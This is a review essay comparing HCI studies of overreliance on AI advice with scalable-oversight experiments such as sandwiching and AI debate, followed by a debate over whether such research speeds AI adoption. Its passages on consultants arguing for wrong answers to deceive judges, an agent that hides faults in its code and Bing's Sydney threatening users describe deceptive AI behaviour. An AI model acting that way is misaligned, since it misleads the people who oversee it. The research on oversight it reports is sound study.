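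The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each one, had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with one that had less but tasted similar. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes, and it recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. Three designs forced some thought by making participants click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

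The table shows what happened on the meals where the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |

The fall from 64% to 48% is statistically significant, but the fall from 30% to 26% could be due to chance. Even the people who had to think first did far worse on these meals than people with no AI. Across all the meals, AI help raised the share of correct ingredients from 42% to 56% or 57%, and the forcing designs did no better than the simple ones.

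Buçinca and colleagues also found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and that those who liked or trusted an interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Usability tests normally measure preference and ease of use, so a product team that relied on them might well have chosen a design that led to more overreliance. "Usability" is therefore a poor label for the study, whose main finding is that the interface people found easier also left them more exposed to mistakes.

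People who said on a short questionnaire that they enjoy mental effort benefited more from the forcing designs than people who did not. On the meals where the AI was wrong, the first group's rate of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% with the forcing designs. The second group's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

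Vaccaro and colleagues asked two questions. The first was whether people do better with AI than without it, which they call augmentation. The second was whether the pair does better than whichever partner is best alone, which they call synergy. To compare tasks with different scoring, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

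with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. On a test where it is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The pairs beat both partners when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when it outperformed people (g = −0.54).

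One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with the same interface. On fake hotel reviews, people working with the AI scored 69%, which was better than people alone (55%) but worse than the AI alone (73%). On pictures of birds, they scored 90%, which was better than either people alone (81%) or the AI alone (73%). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Across the collection, explanations and confidence scores, which many HCI researchers had studied, made no significant difference on average.

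Bainbridge argued in 1983 that an operator cannot sensibly check a controller that does the job better, and she would have expected the losses with stronger AI. But these losses don't show that human checking is useless, because average accuracy counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who stopped one disaster and introduced three trivial errors would lower it. The experiments also differed greatly, so their average result is a weak guide to any particular hospital or office.

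Vaccaro and colleagues work on collective intelligence and management at MIT, and published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, a general science journal. They presented their results as guidance on when to combine people with AI, which most readers would take as a question about performance.

### The sandwiching experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a 2022 preprint by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes the best-known early experiment on scalable oversight. The researchers wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems that outperform them at most things, but no such system existed, so they used sandwiching. This approach, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a model whose ability falls between that of ordinary participants and that of experts.

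In the full design, participants try to get reliable work out of the model by any method that doesn't involve asking the experts or using anything the experts have written. They stop when they are convinced that the model can be trusted, and the experts grade the result only after that. If the result is poor, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is to find a method so dependable that participants succeed on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to grade the people supervising a system that surpasses every expert.

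Bowman and colleagues simplified this for their first trial. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The multiple-choice questions came from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice exam questions, from high school to professional level, and many need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

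Ten people took part, five for each set. The researchers left out the best performer in each group because these two did better unaided than the model did, and sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model. The remaining four people per set answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
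| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pair beat the person alone and the model alone by a wide margin on both sets. The help also made people more confident, raising their average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. This confidence was sometimes misplaced. On the 84 MMLU questions where the group vote was almost certain, the answer was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues did not report how often people accepted a wrong answer from the model, the measure Buçinca and colleagues cared about most, but they saw participants believe false claims that sounded plausible. They concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use. They also noted that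 they had told participants the right answer after every question, which a real supervisor would not have. Bansal and colleagues had also given participants this feedback.

### Debate with human judges

In 2019, Irving and Askell proposed having people act out debates between AI systems. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used both human and AI debaters. The judge answered questions about a text that only the debaters could see. For comparison, the experiment also tested consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half of the time.

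Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% of the time with a human consultant. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When AI filled the expert roles, debate no longer had an advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. This was partly because the AI argued badly for wrong answers, which made consultancy easier to judge.

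A few months later, Khan and colleagues found an advantage for AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Most errors in consultancies happened because judges could not get the key evidence from the consultant, while most errors in debates happened because the debater arguing for the correct answer chose poor quotations.

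### The experiments side by side

| | Bansal and colleagues | Buçinca and colleagues | Bowman and colleagues | *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify reviews, answer law school admission questions | Replace an ingredient in a meal | Answer exam questions and questions on a story | Answer questions about a text the judge cannot see |
| Participants | 1,626 people recruited online | 199 people recruited online | 10 paid participants, 8 in the results | Human judges, with people or AI as experts |
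| Why the advice is wrong | Ordinary model errors | Errors planted by the researchers | Ordinary model errors | The expert has to defend a wrong answer |
| Main outcome | Accuracy of each partner and the pair | Accuracy, and agreement with wrong advice | Accuracy of each partner and the pair | Accuracy with debate and with consultancy |
| Stated motive | Teams that beat either partner, and appropriate trust | Less overreliance | Supervision of systems that outperform people | Supervision of experts who may be unreliable |
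| Venue | CHI | CSCW | Preprint | Preprint |

Bansal and colleagues and Bowman and colleagues ran very similar experiments. Both gave people a fallible AI, compared the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together, and found that the pair did better than either alone. The HCI study, by Bansal and colleagues, was much larger and also separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Neither the methods nor the results justify calling only one of the studies safety research.

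The venue isn't a reason either. It shows which readers the authors wanted, and those readers then apply their usual label.

Bowman and colleagues knew the HCI literature. They wrote that their work had "clear parallels" with research on human-AI decision-making, and called the study by Bansal and colleagues especially relevant. Bansal and colleagues had warned that people may do worse if they see the AI's answer before attempting the problem, and Bowman's participants reported the same thing in their notes. The two HCI papers came out before Bowman's, so they could not have cited it. These few papers cannot show how often either community reads the other's work.

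Two differences matter more. The first is the adviser's incentive. A consultant who has to defend a wrong answer will hide its weaknesses, while the simulated AI in the meal experiment made the same kind of mistake each time and had no incentive to win. A person who learns to catch honest mistakes may still miss deliberate deception. But Bowman's chat assistant was not trying to deceive anyone either, so this difference separates the debate experiments from Bowman's as much as from the HCI ones.

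### Oversight of stronger models

The other difference is in what the researchers want to extrapolate, and it gives the safety side its best argument. Safety researchers want to know how well people can supervise a model as it becomes more capable than they are. An experiment with a single AI at a fixed accuracy shows only how people perform with that AI, and a design that works there may fail with a stronger one. Khan and colleagues found that as a consultant became stronger, judges agreed with it more often and became less accurate as a result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study by Engels and colleagues, who used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, to measure the gap between supervisor and model in four games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but every method worked less well as the supervised model grew stronger.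 Some critics doubt that findings about today's users will carry over to superhuman systems at all.

An HCI researcher can reply that in every case the failure is a person accepting a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues also tested one model at one level of strength, so their results give only a single point on the curve as well. The HCI literature already has a rough version of that curve, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI brought gains where the people were stronger than the AI and losses where they were weaker.

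Later safety research supports this reply. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman's data in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right than people who sent one or none. Recchia and colleagues think part of the original success may have come from people answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy works as long as people know things the model does not, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

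They then ran a similar experiment on subjects their participants were unlikely to know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on three of every four questions. The 192 participants scored about 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, significantly below the model's 75%. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw the model's answer and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. They ended up more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They got 73% or 74% of the questions right, depending on the kind of help they had, and a group of ten who used only web search got 73%.

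The MMLU result and Recchia's first experiment fit the pattern from the meta-analysis. On MMLU, Bowman's participants did as well alone as the model did when asked directly, and the pair did better than either. In Recchia's first experiment, the model scored about 20 points higher than the people, and the pair scored lower than the model. Timed QuALITY fits less well, because the model was better than the people but the pair still outscored it. Participants could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story, so the ease of checking an answer may matter as well as the size of the model's lead. Both research communities could test this, but they would need to vary both the model's strength and the effort of checking.

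The argument about stronger models justifies a separate label for experiments that vary the model's strength or give it a reason to mislead. It doesn't explain why Bowman's experiment counts as safety and Bansal's does not. The only remaining difference between the two is their stated purpose.

### Complementarity as a goal for oversight

In December 2024, safety researchers at Google DeepMind proposed human-AI complementarity as a goal for oversight in a post. Complementarity means that people and AI together do better than either alone, the standard Bansal and colleagues had used at CHI. The researchers applied it to rating an AI system's output, and suggested assigning each case to a human or AI rater, whichever was more likely to be right.

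For complementarity to last, people have to stay better than AI at something. The post suggested human values, arguing that they keep changing and that people are by definition more accurate about them, so AI systems would always need to consult people. One commenter objected that this assumption is convenient for easy problems but fails on hard ones, because people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their earlier answers on reflection. The commenter also expected AI systems to become good at predicting what people would say in new situations. If so, even this advantage could shrink, and the meta-analysis suggests that pairing people with AI stops helping when the person has no advantage.

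The same reader liked the post but wanted more translation between AI and HCI jargon, and noted that it never used the term "active learning". In machine learning, this means that a system chooses which cases people should label, often those where its predictions are least certain. The reader evidently knew the idea from machine learning and recognized it in the post under another name.

The experiments in this section need the same kind of translation.

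| What happens | In HCI papers | In scalable oversight papers |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gives its answer and argues for it | Recommendation with explanation | Open consultancy |
| The person reads arguments for two rival answers | Explaining the top two predictions | Double consultancy, similar to a one-round debate |
| The person gives the final answer | User or decision-maker | Judge or overseer |
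| The person accepts a wrong answer | Overreliance | Inappropriate deference |

These matches show that researchers in the two fields have repeated each other's work, though they are not exact, since a full debate also lets each side reply to the other. Bansal and colleagues found that giving people arguments for two answers instead of one made them less likely to follow a mistaken AI, but did not improve overall accuracy. Similarly, Recchia and colleagues reported in 2025 that arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but not overall.

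### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tested debate with more people and stronger models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate. After consultancy, their accuracy was 60.0%, slightly lower than before.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. They set up the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The gains are real but modest, since a judge guessing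 at random between the two answers would be right half the time. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the rise they report there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, is not statistically significant.

In these experiments the single consultant is often arguing for a falsehood. Recchia and colleagues think a fairer comparison is an AI that argues for its own best answer, which is how most people get AI advice. In 2025 they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten that kind of adviser. Debate may therefore protect people from a dishonest adviser without helping them use an ordinary one.

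Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, which would make experiments and training much cheaper. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Results from AI judges are therefore a poor substitute for experiments on people.

The newest meta-analysis is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents search for new experiments on generative AI, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and update the averages. The October 2026 release covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, with almost no overlap with the 2024 collection. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), even though the AI was much more capable.

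Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, included the AI working alone. Most recent experiments could therefore show that AI helps people, but not that people made the AI's results worse. The human checks on the pipeline were also small, with the researchers reviewing 30 papers at each stage.

Explanations had made no difference in 2024, but were now associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bansal and colleagues. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average score, even if it also leads them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

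Both meta-analyses accepted only peer-reviewed papers, and the 2026 search began with the Association for Computing Machinery's library and another large academic index. Bowman and colleagues had measured people alone, the model alone and the pair. Vaccaro and colleagues needed that comparison, but the Bowman paper did not qualify because it was a preprint.

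## The worry that better human-AI collaboration speeds adoption, 2022–2026

Experiments on overreliance look for ways to make people safer users of AI. Some members of the safety community doubt that this makes the world safer, because more people will want a tool that seldom misleads them. Their argument has several steps:

1. People use a tool more if it is easy to use and gives them results they can rely on.
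2. More use brings the developer revenue, and customers come to depend on the tool.
3. Revenue attracts investment, which pays for stronger systems, so these arrive sooner.
4. Customers who depend on a system resist giving it up, so anyone who discovers a danger late will struggle to reverse the deployment.
5. Society therefore has less time to learn how to control advanced AI, and fewer chances to turn back.

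The first step, that people use a tool more when it is useful and easy to use, has the best evidence. In 1989, the information systems researcher Fred Davis asked 152 people how useful and how easy to use they found certain computer programs. In his first study, reported use had a correlation of 0.63 with usefulness and 0.45 with ease of use. His analysis suggested that ease of use mattered mainly because it made a program seem more useful. Davis relied on people's own reports, but few designers would dispute the finding. The later steps depend on how markets and organisations respond, and the safety community disagrees about how large those effects are.

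The argument applies even to research that doesn't change the AI model. For example, a clearer display of a model's confidence may lead a hospital to buy the system. The safety community's best-known rule about harmful side effects deals mainly with changes to the model, so it only partly covers this case.

### Capabilities externalities and the checklist

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to existential risk for machine learning researchers, Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety work. A researcher who improves a model's score on a safety measure may have improved only that aspect of the model, or may have raised the score by making the model more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not regard capabilities as bad in themselves. A more capable model avoids some mistakes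 but can also do more damage, so the effect of greater capability on total risk is unclear.

Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by matching its stated confidence to how often it is right, or by honestly reporting what it represents internally. Knowing more facts is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. They make a similar point about training on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models.

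They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both a safety goal and general capabilities, such as image recognition accuracy, and to show that safety improved by more than it would have by default. Most HCI experiments on overreliance would pass this test easily. For example, Bansal and colleagues changed what people saw beside the AI's answer, and the model was equally accurate in every condition.

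The paper also contains a fifteen-item questionnaire, the "X-Risk Sheet". Researchers tick one item if their work advances any of a long list of general goals, including "executing clear instructions, helpfulness, informativeness". Research that helps people get more out of a chatbot could qualify. Another item marks down work that depends on human reliability, which Hendrycks and Mazeika justify with a maxim they call Gilb's law of unreliability: "Any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable." A further item covers methods that greatly reduce a system's economic usefulness, because competitive companies may refuse to adopt them.

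Applied to three kinds of interaction research, these items might give the following results.

| Research result | Depends on human reliability | Costs economic usefulness | Advances a general goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layout that lets people use a chatbot's answers faster | Not strongly | No | Yes, helpfulness |
| A delay that makes people think before they see the AI's advice | Yes | Yes, it slows work down | No |
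| A method for programmers to inspect code written by an AI agent | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Interaction research can therefore get a tick both for making AI more useful and for making it less useful. Human oversight is at a particular disadvantage because it always depends partly on people.

Hendrycks and Mazeika state that no single answer on the sheet decides whether work reduces existential risk, so it would be too harsh to treat ticks as a verdict. When they fill in the sheet for a paper on adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to inputs designed to fool it, they tick the box for competitive pressures because the method lowers accuracy and takes more computing power. They still present the paper as one that reduces risk.

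Their main text is more favourable to human factors than the questionnaire suggests. They describe safety as a property of a whole system of people, organisations and machines, and consider it simplistic to require every project to reduce risk directly. They count better monitoring tools and "reducing the potential for human error" as indirect contributions. They mention alarm fatigue, operators' tendency to ignore warnings after too many false ones, and list the loss of human know-how among the routes to catastrophe. An HCI researcher could use the full paper to make a good case for a study of overreliance, but might conclude from the tick boxes alone that the safety community did not want it.

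In forum posts on what he called pragmatic AI safety, Hendrycks used this analysis to advise the safety community. He argued that researchers could avoid capabilities externalities in more than a dozen lines of work, so they could do tractable research without accepting faster progress.

### The objection that the rule excludes too much

In January 2023, a forum user posted a *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, in which Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that capabilities research and alignment research were "almost the same thing". Two readers then argued at length about whether safety researchers should avoid work that makes AI more useful. The reader who opposed such a rule was evidently Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, since another participant mentions his early work on human feedback. The reader who defended it was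 evidently Hendrycks, since he gives the X-Risk Sheet's list of general goals as his own definition of general capabilities.

Christiano rejected Altman's view that making AI more capable makes it safer. He was most worried about systems that try to cause harm, and weak systems cannot cause much. But he thought it was a mistake to avoid all safety work that improves a product. His main examples were robustness and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers the second scores highly.

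Hendrycks replied that many safety topics had no externality, including most research on adversarial robustness, transparency and honesty. Christiano disagreed, arguing that companies hesitate to deploy AI because it is unreliable and confidently states falsehoods, so any research that really fixes these faults makes AI products more valuable. A rule against adding value, he argued, would exclude much of the work the safety community already accepted. In a related discussion, another forum writer compared such a rule to asking renewable energy researchers to prove that their own work emits no carbon.

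Hendrycks answered that he had never equated general capabilities with commercial value. For example, adversarial training made image models less accurate on ordinary pictures, even if it made them easier to sell. He accepted that systems people view as safe are more likely to be deployed, and that safety research could therefore hasten existential risk without improving capabilities. He considered this effect very small compared with direct work on capabilities. He added that giving it much weight would also count against talking about existential risk, since that too draws attention and investment to AI.

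They also disagreed about how to make the trade. Christiano proposed a formula:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI development

where X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. One project might produce 1 unit of safety and no acceleration, and another 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration. The second project is better as long as X is below 9, because 10 − 9 = 1. A researcher who insists on no acceleration at all would choose the first project whatever the value of X.

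Hendrycks agreed that the balance of safety and capabilities was the right standard in principle, but he did not trust researchers to apply it. He argued that they work under competitive pressure and have reasons to persuade themselves that their own capabilities work is worthwhile, so a simple rule to minimize externalities would lead to better decisions. Christiano thought the effect on AI progress was too small to justify such a rule. He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He described this as a rough argument that needed checking against the facts of each case.

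Neither Christiano nor Hendrycks mentioned HCI, but both positions apply to it. Christiano's would support research that makes human oversight work better, even if it somewhat increased adoption. Hendrycks's implies that researchers should ask whether their work improves general capabilities, and most interface research does not. Both accepted that adoption is a real side effect but thought it was small. Anyone who excludes human-AI interaction from safety research because it speeds adoption needs a stronger claim than either of them made.

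### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far safety scores can be separated from general capabilities. For each of dozens of language models, the researchers combined scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capabilities score. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score across the models. Several correlated closely, including a popular test of truthfulness and a test of moral judgement. Others did not, such as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

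Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety. This can happen in interaction research too. If a company replaces its model with a better one, the accuracy of people working with it will probably rise, as the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues would predict. The company could report this as an improvement in human oversight even if people had become worse at noticing the remaining errors. To rule that out, researchers have to compare interfaces that use the same model, or count separately the cases where the AI is wrong. Bansal and Buçinca had already done both.

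The correlations in *Safetywashing* cannot measure adoption. They describe differences between models, whereas the adoption worry concerns a fixed model that reaches more people.

### ChatGPT as the test case

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one widely reported estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Its success seemed to support the worry, because both a safety technique and an interface had contributed to it.

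In the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Altman attributes much of ChatGPT's adoption to its interface. OpenAI had offered the model to programmers for about ten months before it made ChatGPT. Altman believed that people wanted to use such models through dialogue, and the company kept encouraging others to build a product that let them. Nobody quite did, so OpenAI built one. "I think the pieces were there for a while," he said. If he is right, the conversational design led to use that the model's abilities alone had not. But Altman also said that he did not know why ChatGPT had surprised people, and he had an interest in presenting it as a small step that the public should have expected.

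Others gave the credit to RLHF. Some in the safety community argued that practical alignment work like this speeds up the whole field, because companies and investors would have avoided a chatbot that insulted its users. One writer compared it to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so the mechanism is part of what makes the danger possible.

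In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers who practise on present systems gain the engineering skill they will need for later alignment methods. He thought that a safety community that deliberately avoided any problem whose solution would make AI useful would be unable to put its own ideas into practice. He did not claim that every advance in RLHF also advanced alignment.

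One reader argued in the comments on the post that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The reader compared the effect to adding some $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that models had improved a good deal since GPT-3, that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He thought ChatGPT had a large effect because the public had underestimated language models, and that people would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

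The two came closer to agreement when pressed for numbers. The reader put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He put the total effect of the decision to release ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The reader thought this money was three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it went directly towards general intelligence. After adding a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more, the reader estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

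These estimates are guesses by two informed people working from uncertain inputs. Another commenter doubted the total and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies in 2023. Still, the estimates give a rough upper limit for the worry as it applies to HCI. Even in the higher one, the most successful AI product of its time accounts for less than four months of acceleration. An ordinary paper about explanations or confidence scores can hardly account for more than a tiny fraction of that.

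But weeks may be the wrong measure. The reader worried more that ChatGPT had made regulation harder and brought in new competitors, since Microsoft and Google seemed less careful than the labs already in the lead. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome rules that burdened their smaller rivals.

A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, provided a crude test when it threatened and insulted some users. The reader believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and took its failure as evidence that RLHF makes the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. But the belief about its training rested on an outsider's guess, and Sydney could also search the web, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it.

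In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture, a London AI company founded to work on alignment, rejected the reasoning on Christiano's side. It criticised two common defences of advancing AI capabilities. One is that the work does little harm if others would soon have done the same. The other is that researchers should draw out the abilities of existing models early, so that they don't come as a shock later. Conjecture held that both understate the downsides, and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing capabilities.

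The defence that others would do it anyway is stronger for interfaces than for training methods, because any company can copy a chat window once it has seen one. But that ease of copying also weakens Altman's story, which doesn't explain why nobody had built a popular one during those ten months.

Christiano and Hendrycks had also argued about ChatGPT in the exchange under the interview. Hendrycks blamed an alignment team at OpenAI for making it arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have. Christiano blamed the decision to give the public free access. He pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without attracting much attention. In Christiano's view, the developer's decision to release a product matters far more than the research behind it.

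### An adoption sum

For ordinary mistakes, the worry comes down to simple multiplication:

total harm = number of uses × rate of undetected errors × average severity

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI system for 100,000 diagnoses a month. The system is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors miss 40% of those errors, so 4% of diagnoses contain an uncaught error. Each uncaught error costs €500 in repeated treatment. Designers then improve the interface, and doctors miss only 20% of the errors.

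| | Old interface | New interface, same use | New interface, use doubles | New interface, use triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses with AI | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Undetected error rate | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Undetected errors | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Cost | €2 million | €1 million | €2 million | €3 million |

The new interface reduces the harm only if use grows by a smaller factor than the error rate falls. Here the error rate halves, so the benefit disappears once use doubles. If the error rate fell by only 20%, a 25% increase in use would cancel the benefit, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

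Real figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. Buçinca's forcing designs cut one kind of error by a quarter, so use would have to grow by a third to cancel the gain. That seems unlikely, since participants found the designs more complex. The worry therefore applies best to improvements that people enjoy. A design that adds friction reduces errors and probably use as well, and the drop in use may keep a company from ever adopting it.

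The table leaves out the errors that doctors make without AI. Suppose the hospitals make 300,000 diagnoses a month and unaided doctors make an uncaught error in 3% of cases. With the old interface, there are 10,000 uncaught errors, 4,000 in the 100,000 cases where doctors use AI and 6,000 in the rest. If the new interface spreads to every case, the total falls to 6,000. Errors that involve AI have risen by half, but total errors have fallen by 40%. Anyone who uses the adoption argument about medicine or driving has to say whether the harms from AI or the total harms matter.

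The severity of mistakes can change too. Doctors who trust the new interface may start to use it for cancer after using it only for skin rashes. If the average mistake then cost three times as much, harm would rise from €2 million to €3 million even if use stayed the same.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum works for mistakes that are frequent, small and separate, but catastrophic risk has none of these features. Hendrycks and Mazeika express reliability in "nines", where a system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. The new interface in the example improves reliability from 1.4 nines to 1.7, which is worthwhile in a hospital that can correct most of its mistakes. But an existential catastrophe is permanent, so it must never happen, and 1.7 nines would be far too few.

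Experiments also cannot measure the relevant risk per use. If each use of some future system carried a one-in-a-billion chance of an irreversible disaster, 100 million uses a year would make the chance of a disaster nearly 10% a year. An interface that halved the risk per use but tripled the number of uses would raise it to about 14%. A study of sixty doctors, or even sixty thousand, could not distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in two billion. The calculation also assumes that uses are independent, but copies of one model share the same flaws and might all fail at once.

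The risk equation that Hendrycks and Mazeika take from safety engineering shows better where interaction research comes in:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

They intend the equation to be notional, with the multiplication signs indicating only that the factors interact. A better interface reduces vulnerability because people catch more errors. Wider adoption increases exposure. Long reliance can reduce the ability to cope, as when Bainbridge's operators lost the skill to run the plant by hand. If revenue from adoption pays for stronger models, the hazard also grows. The hospital calculation includes only the first two effects and assumes constant severity.

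*When is AI safety research harmful*, a forum post, argues that a very powerful system might stay undeployed because its failures make it unprofitable. For example, a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies would not sell. People might also refuse to deploy a system they expected to kill them, but they could still go ahead if they underestimated the danger to themselves or if most of the harm fell on others. Research that removes the visible failures could make a powerful system profitable to deploy without reducing the deeper danger.

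*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a report on how to promote alignment in the public interest, describes a similar "dangerous valley problem": making a system somewhat safer can make its developer willing to deploy it before it is safe enough. The report also warns that better alignment could persuade people that risks are low, leading them to neglect other precautions. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that possibility, but in 2022 they were more concerned that many companies made no credible effort at safety.

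Interface research could increase risk by leading people to trust AI agents too much. For example, a display might help programmers catch nearly all the careless mistakes in an agent's code, and their manager, seeing the good record, might let the agent work on critical systems. If the display was never tested against an agent that hides faults on purpose, the record is little evidence about that danger. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating which kinds of error they tested, but a sales department may leave that out.

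Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail in obvious ways, which points to a different remedy. An interface can make people more accurate by hiding the machine's weaknesses or by exposing them. Displays that expose weaknesses teach users where the system fails, and this may slow adoption where caution is needed most. Altman made a related argument for early release in the interview, saying that OpenAI wanted people and institutions to become familiar with weak systems while the stakes were relatively low. His argument assumes that people learn from small failures faster than developers build stronger systems. If use also speeds up development, early release leaves people less time to learn.

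### Whether HCI research reaches products

The worry depends on interfaces making a large difference to how much people use AI. Besides ChatGPT, some company figures suggest that they do. In May 2025, Google said that AI Overviews, the generated summaries it places above search results, had increased searching by more than 10% in its biggest markets for the kinds of query that show them. The company had mainly changed where people encountered the technology, since they did not have to open a chatbot. By the calculation above, a 10% increase in use would cancel out a fall of about 9% in the error rate.

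Anthropic reported in September 2025 that use of Claude Code, its programming agent, had grown more than tenfold in the three months after its full launch. Programmers can run the agent in the command window where they already work. But Anthropic released stronger models on the same day as the full launch, so the figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from the interface. Anthropic was also advertising its success. A proper test would give comparable groups the same model through different interfaces and track their use over several months, and the announcement doesn't describe one.

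Academic research on interfaces may not drive adoption, even if interfaces themselves do. A study presented in 2025 at CHIWORK, an ACM symposium on HCI and work, found that human-centred AI research rarely reaches patents or products. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), by Hancheng Cao and colleagues, looked across HCI as a whole and traced about 70,000 citations from US patents to papers at leading HCI venues. Patents had cited 20.1% of papers from those venues, roughly twice the share for leading science venues in general. The average delay between a paper and the patent that cited it was 10.5 years, and growing.

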